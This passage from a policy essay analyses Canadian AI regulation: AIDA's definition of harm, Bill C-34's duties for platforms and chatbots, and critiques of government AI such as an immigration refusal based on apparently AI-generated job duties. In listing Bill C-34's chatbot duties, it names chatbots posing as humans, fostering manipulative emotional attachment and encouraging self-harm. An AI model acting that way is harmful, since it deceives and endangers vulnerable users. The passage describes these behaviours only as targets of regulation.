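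Solomon did not reject regulation altogether. He wanted to avoid putting a saddle on "the bucking bronco called AI innovation" while making sure that it did not kick anyone in the face. Still, the ministry's double role as promoter and regulator of AI had become more pronounced. The worry about AIDA was that a ministry promoting AI would enforce the law too gently. Now a minister whose priorities were mostly promotional had a large say in whether there would be an AI law to enforce.

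In November 2025, Tusikov and Haggart accused Ottawa of neglecting its role as a regulator. Their criticism fits this situation well, although they did not mention the ministry's double mandate.

Tusikov and Haggart did allege a conflict of interest in the case of Cohere, a Toronto AI company that had an agreement with the federal government to improve operations in the public service. In Policy Options, they argue that a company that provides AI services has a conflict of interest in identifying where and when government should use AI. They would rather leave this to an experienced public service with no ties to a for-profit technology firm. The argument about ISED is similar because it also concerns a body with a stake in a judgement it has to make, though ISED's stake came from its public mandate rather than a commercial interest.

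Their argument is sound to the extent that Cohere was helping to choose how its tools would be used as well as supplying them. They acknowledge that few details were public. They describe the agreement as a $240-million deal signed in the summer of 2025, but BetaKit reported that June that the previous government had already committed up to $240 million towards a data centre for Cohere. The sum probably belongs to that earlier commitment. If they are mistaken, the error affects the size of the deal but not the conflict of interest.

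Solomon sounded keener on regulation a year later. In September 2026, he promised a technology super-regulator "with teeth", according to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (Nichols, 2026). Lawyers interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (Mach, 2026) expected the government to spread AI safeguards across several laws.

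### Fifty decisions in Bill C-34

One of those laws may be Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers AI chatbots. Marc Miller, the culture minister, tabled it in June 2026. The objection to delegation still applies to this bill, but the objection to ISED's double role largely does not, because the bill would create a separate Digital Safety Commission.

Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who had also signed the September 2023 letter, counted 50 key decisions that Bill C-34 leaves for later. He published the count in *The Law to Be Named Later* (2026) the day after Miller tabled the bill. Canadian Lawyer's *Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids* breaks the count down into 19 decisions for cabinet and 31 powers for the commission to make regulations. The bill creates the institutions, caps the penalties and sets the minimum age for social media accounts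 at 16. Geist explains that it leaves open which services the law covers, what counts as adequate age verification and what design features platforms must build.

The count gives every power equal weight, so it cannot show that Bill C-34 leaves more of its substance to later rules than AIDA did. The breakdown is more useful because it shows that more than half of the decisions would go to a commission outside the ministry, which is closer to the securities model than anything in AIDA. But the commission does not exist yet, and companies would again have to wait for it to write the rules before they knew what the law required.

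The government has defended creating the regulator before setting the rules. When asked what standards a platform would have to meet to be exempt from the age limit, Miller said Canada needed "a regulator in place that can put together precisely these guidelines", as Geist (2026) reports in *Regulator First, Rules Later*. Another MP claimed that settling every issue in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, which Geist (2026) found implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*. Parliament could settle the main questions, such as which services the law covers, in far fewer pages and leave technical standards to the commission.

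The same problem has come up with Bill C-22, on police and intelligence access to data, where the regulations may take years. In *Years of Uncertainty*, Geist (2026) says the government usually leaves key decisions in digital bills to slow regulations. He raised the issue again before the Commons heritage committee on 1 December 2026, as he recounts in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026).

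## What counts as harm, and what Tusikov and Haggart would regulate instead

AIDA defined harm in the bill itself rather than leaving the definition to regulations, and the government kept that definition when it proposed to rewrite much of the rest in November 2023. Many critics thought the definition too narrow because it counted only harm to individuals. Tusikov and Haggart are not known to have made this criticism in their own articles. When they wrote about harm from AI in April 2026, they were mainly concerned with governments' use of AI to cut costs, which AIDA did not regulate.

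### Harm and biased output

*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the bill's wording with the government's changes. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual.

The bill treated "biased output" separately from harm and did not require anyone to have suffered a loss. It covered unjustified discrimination, whether "directly or indirectly" and whether on one ground or a combination. In its companion document, the Government of Canada said that this included bias through proxies, meaning variables that stand in for race, sex or another ground. The document used lending to show what could be justified. A lender has good reason to consider income, even though it correlates with race and gender, but the lender's system could not amplify that correlation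 or treat proxies for race as signs of creditworthiness.

The duty to assess and mitigate risks covered both harm and biased output, and so did the minister's power to demand records. But biased output alone did not trigger the duty to notify the minister or the minister's power to stop the use of a system.

### A hiring tool, a data centre and a benefits office

Suppose that 5,000 people from one ethnic group apply for jobs through a screening tool, and the tool lowers their callback rate from 10% to 8%. Employers call back 400 of them instead of 500. If the tool only removed callbacks and added none, 4,500 of the 4,600 who hear nothing would have heard nothing anyway. Each of the 4,600 has about a 2% chance of being one of the 100 who lost a callback, so none of them can show an economic loss.

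AIDA would probably still have covered this case, as long as the tool counted as high-impact. The business would have had to look for the risk of bias in advance, even if no victim could be identified. The main dispute would have been whether the bias was justified, for example because the tool screened for a licence that the job required and that fewer people in the group held. The group would also have had to share a prohibited ground of discrimination, so the bill would have helped applicants who had only a poor neighbourhood in common only if the neighbourhood was a proxy for something like race.

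The bill would not have covered most of the environmental damage from a data centre. A neighbour whose well ran dry might have suffered damage to property, but carbon emissions and a depleted public river are not losses to any one individual. Its duties also concerned risks from the use of a particular high-impact system, while a data centre may run many systems for many customers.

It is debatable whether an AI act should deal with this, since environmental law and provincial regulators can. But BetaKit reports that the data centre framework Ottawa released in September 2026 asks companies to follow guidelines for responsible development without requiring them to. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth".

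Unlike the harm in the data centre case, a wrongful benefits decision would have fit the act's definition of harm, because losing a benefit is an economic loss to an individual. But the act excluded federal institutions, so a federal agency that wrongly refused a claim would have owed no duties under it. The act probably wouldn't have covered a provincial welfare ministry either, because paying benefits is not interprovincial trade.

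### Who made the group-harm criticism

Much of the criticism of the definition came from the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF). Rosel Kim, a staff lawyer, and Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, wrote LEAF's September 2023 brief. The recommendations listed in LEAF's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* include expanding both definitions and applying the act to government. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Thomasen asked for definitions that covered proxies and harm to groups.

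The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Brief on Bill C-27* (2023) adopted LEAF's argument that AI also threatens rights that a group holds as a whole, such as language rights, collective privacy and union rights. It proposed extending the definition of harm to cover "an identifiable group" and public or collectively owned property.

Others agreed that AIDA defined harm too narrowly. Erica Ifill, a journalist, told the committee that the definition was so "specific, siloed and individualized" that the legislation was toothless, according to openparliament.ca. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objected to AIDA's "narrow conception of harm" in evidence published by the House of Commons. A critic quoted in Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* said the definitions missed harms such as election interference and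 environmental damage. Outside civil society, Alexander Jarvie, a partner at a business law firm, also thought AIDA should address harm to groups, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

The government had already addressed harm to groups in the companion document, six months before LEAF's brief. It argued that individual harms can spread across a group, which makes them more severe, and that the rule on biased output dealt with collective harm. That rule largely covers discrimination, and the words "directly or indirectly" gave some support for covering proxies, but this approach doesn't cover election interference, which can damage a vote without any particular voter losing anything.

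Under the proposed rewording, economic loss to an identifiable group would count as harm. The 100 lost callbacks in the hiring case could then have been material harm, which the business would have had to report.

The November 2023 amendments partly addressed the critics' concerns. Cabinet would have had to consider effects on Canadian society before changing the list of high-impact uses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada presented this requirement as a response to feedback about cumulative and social harm. A company putting a high-impact system on the market would have had to assess the system's "adverse impacts", a broader term than harm. But it would have had to mitigate only harm and biased output, so it could have recorded a social effect without doing anything about it.

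### Robodebt and three Canadian cases

In April 2026, Tusikov and Haggart wrote in Policy Options about the Carney government's plan to deploy AI across the public service while cutting 28,000 jobs by 2029. They expected the plan to worsen service and endanger people's lives. Their main foreign example is robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia introduced in 2016 to recover welfare overpayments.

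Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then properly claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those spent out of work. The scheme treated the difference as a debt, and the person had to disprove it.

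Tusikov and Haggart write that robodebt wrongly identified 450,000 people as involved in fraud. The Federal Court of Australia put the number at about 433,000 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), and the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion. Their figure is close, but the government claimed it had overpaid these people, which is different from accusing them all of fraud. The A$475 million in compensation they mention came from a second settlement in 2025, on top of A$112 million agreed in 2020.

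They also attribute at least three suicides to the scheme. The royal commission that investigated robodebt heard from bereaved families and concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. But robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Officials chose an unlawful rule and removed most of the human checks on it, so the case is better evidence against automating to save money than against AI.

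The Canadian immigration case did involve generative AI. Powell (2026) recounts that in February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was a research fellow at McMaster University. IRCC said her job duties, which it described as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, did not match the work experience she had claimed.

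Tusikov and Haggart overstate what IRCC admitted when they write that it acknowledged using generative AI to reject the application. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the Toronto Star's account of a disclaimer in the refusal. According to the disclaimer, an officer had verified all the generated content, and generative AI had not made or recommended the decision. Adé's lawyer, not IRCC, said that the system had "hallucinated" the job description. That is the most likely explanation, but an officer could also have mixed up two files.

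IRCC's position is also hard to reconcile with its earlier assurances. In its *Question Period Note*, IRCC says it does not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". Tusikov and Haggart reject the distinction IRCC could draw between summarising a file and decision-making, because an officer who relies on a false summary may make a wrong decision even if the tool recommends nothing.

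The third case is Project UNIR, Quebec's 2025 overhaul of social assistance, which uses algorithms to help determine eligibility. Tusikov and Haggart write that it replaced agents who followed a client's file from start to finish with officials in different regions who each handle part of it. They write that one man killed himself after staff wrongly told him he was ineligible, and that the mistake was worse because no agent knew his file. That points to the reorganisation of the work more than to the algorithm. It is unconfirmed whether a coroner or any other official body has linked his death to the project.

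Tusikov and Haggart similarly attribute three deaths from listeria in 2024 to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's use of an algorithm and bad data to choose which plants to investigate. At most, the algorithm led the agency to leave a contaminated plant uninspected. An inspection might not have prevented the deaths.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Governments usually respond to such cases by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system or approves its results. Tusikov and Haggart give reasons to doubt that this works. Automated systems often limit how much frontline staff can use their own judgement. People tend to treat a computer's output as authoritative, and they have less time to question it after job cuts. Staff who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to catch its errors.

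The Adé case supports Tusikov and Haggart whichever explanation is right. If the disclaimer was accurate, an officer checked the job description and still missed that it was for a different kind of work.

This argument also applies to AIDA, although Tusikov and Haggart did not say so. The amendments required anyone running a high-impact system to ensure that people oversaw it, in accordance with regulations. The companion document called for "meaningful oversight", but neither it nor the amended bill specified how much time a reviewer should have or how many files one person could handle.

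Tusikov and Haggart conclude that these technologies need human review at every step, and therefore a larger and more skilled workforce than the government plans to keep. This is convincing for decisions about residence or income, but it goes too far for routine work such as sorting email, where checking a sample may be enough. They also do not compare the systems' error rates with those of officials working without them, so a few bad cases cannot show that AI has made decisions worse overall.

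### Whether generative AI can be trusted

Tusikov and Haggart also object to the technology itself. They argue that because generative AI predicts which words are likely to come next, it will sometimes present false information as true, and that nobody can fix this. They conclude that its output "can never be fully trusted".

That does not follow, because people can sometimes check the output without trusting the system that produced it. For example, an AI system can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

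Their warning is much stronger for everyday factual questions. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline for an application, no proof checker can catch the error, and the person has to find a reliable source to check the date.

Government casework resembles the question about a deadline more than the proof, because no program can certify that a person deserves a benefit. An official can still compare an AI summary with the original application, which in Adé's case would have exposed the error in minutes. So whether a department can trust the output depends partly on whether it gives staff time to check it.

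### What they would do about government AI

Tusikov and Haggart accept that AI may have some uses in government. They want officials to consider each use separately, paying close attention to the people who will operate the system and those it will affect, and never to adopt a system mainly to cut costs. They do not say who should approve a system or what test it should have to pass.

Ottawa already has something similar on paper, because the Treasury Board's directive requires impact assessments for automated decision systems. Joanna Redden of Western University and Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University wrote in Western News in April 2024 that the government had published only 18 of these assessments in about five years. Their register listed 303 uses of AI by government agencies in Canada. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since the directive does not cover every use or every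 level of government, but they suggest that the public sees few of the assessments. Case-by-case approval would need a body that can refuse a system and must publish its reasons.

### The argument against Bill C-34

Tusikov and Haggart set out their alternative for private companies in a July 2026 Policy Options article on Bill C-34. The bill centres on a "duty to act responsibly", under which a service must take adequate measures against harm, as judged by a regulator. Tusikov and Haggart consider this largely voluntary regulation that relies on companies to police themselves.

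Tusikov and Haggart rely on the Australian scholar John Braithwaite's model of responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with education and shaming, then moves up to sanctions and criminal prosecution if a company keeps misbehaving. They combine it with a scale that runs from companies keen to comply, through the confused and careless, to "criminals and chancers". They argue that a duty to act responsibly suits companies that are at worst confused, while X, Meta and Google have a long record of amplifying hate speech and misinformation.

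Tusikov and Haggart also compare social media companies to tobacco firms. A daycare can take a duty of care seriously because its business does not depend on harming children, but a social media company earns money by keeping people engaged and collecting their data, so it has a reason to resist any rule that would reduce either. They add that the Trump administration's hostility to regulating American technology firms encourages this resistance.

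They would have an independent regulator make binding rules on two things:

- **Design.** The regulator could require recommendation algorithms to slow the spread of discriminatory material or to give weight to accuracy.
- **Business models.** It could limit the collection and sale of data, and push companies towards subscriptions or towards advertising based on what a user is searching for or reading instead of on personal traits.

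Supporters of the duty argue that companies know their own systems best and that services differ too much for one set of detailed rules. The Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression, which developed the idea, wanted platforms to show that they were taking reasonable measures and adjusting them when necessary. Legal scholar Vivek Krishnamurthy called the duty an alternative to both American immunity for platforms and "European-style prescriptive regulation".

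Bill C-34 is also less voluntary than Tusikov and Haggart suggest. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), the new Digital Safety Commission could compel documents, hold hearings and issue orders enforceable as Federal Court orders. Offences would carry fines of up to $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Some duties are fixed rules, such as the minimum age for social media accounts. The orders and fines would give the commission much of what it would need to escalate as Braithwaite recommends.

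Tusikov and Haggart reply that even large fines will not make hostile companies comply meaningfully. But the rules they propose would also have to be enforced with fines or orders. The advantage of specific rules is that breaches are easier to prove. For example, a regulator can more easily establish whether a platform used personal traits to target an advertisement than whether its safety measures were "adequate".

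Rules on what algorithms promote would carry a risk, because they would give a public body more influence over what people see. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group already warns, in *Much Needed Online Safety Rules Must Not be Used as Backdoor* (2026), that the bill's broad definitions of terrorism and violent extremism will lead to the censorship of lawful speech. Limits on data collection avoid most of this problem, so they are the better half of Tusikov and Haggart's proposal.

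### Chatbots and the bill's progress

Bill C-34 also has a duty to act responsibly for AI chatbots. Torys explains that operators would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and of four kinds of harmful behaviour:

- posing as a human being
- posing as a licensed professional and giving advice that a user could reasonably rely on
- using manipulative techniques to create an emotional attachment that encourages the user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality
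- encouraging self-harm, suicide or acts that could cause death or serious injury

They would also need emergency measures for users in crisis. Tusikov and Haggart mention chatbots only briefly, and nearly all their evidence concerns social media. Their argument about advertising applies less well to a chatbot funded by subscriptions, though its maker may still want users to become attached to it.

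The government introduced the bill on 10 June 2026. It was not yet law in mid-September, and Geist was still proposing changes to it before a Commons committee on 1 December. Even if it passes, it will not replace AIDA, and its duties will not cover the hiring tool, the data centre or the benefits office.

### The 2026 strategy and the transparency consultation

The national AI strategy of June 2026 did little to fill these gaps. Its first pillar is "protecting Canadians", but McLauchlan reports in *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (2026) that the strategy proposed no new rules for how companies and individuals use AI. It promised privacy and online safety laws instead, while acknowledging that AI would make "consequential decisions" in hiring, lending, health care and public services.

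In its strategy, Ottawa promised that new privacy law would stop companies from using people's data for surveillance pricing, which means charging customers different prices based on what a company knows about them. This is close to what Tusikov and Haggart want because it would restrict a way of making money from data, though not the advertising model that they blame for most of the harm. They still disagree sharply with Ottawa about government AI, because Ottawa wants to deploy it at scale and they want each use justified first.

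ISED's consultation on AI transparency, which closed on 22 September 2026, covered what companies should disclose. In his submission, Geist recommended a law that would make AI companies publicly disclose their safety policies, the works in their training data, and government demands for user data (*An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, 2026). He also expected that Bill C-36, the privacy bill, would not make automated decisions more transparent before 2030.

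Disclosure would help critics of AI systems find evidence, which has been hard to get in cases like Adé's. But a company could meet all three of Geist's requirements without changing its product or how it makes money, and Tusikov and Haggart want the regulator to be able to change both.
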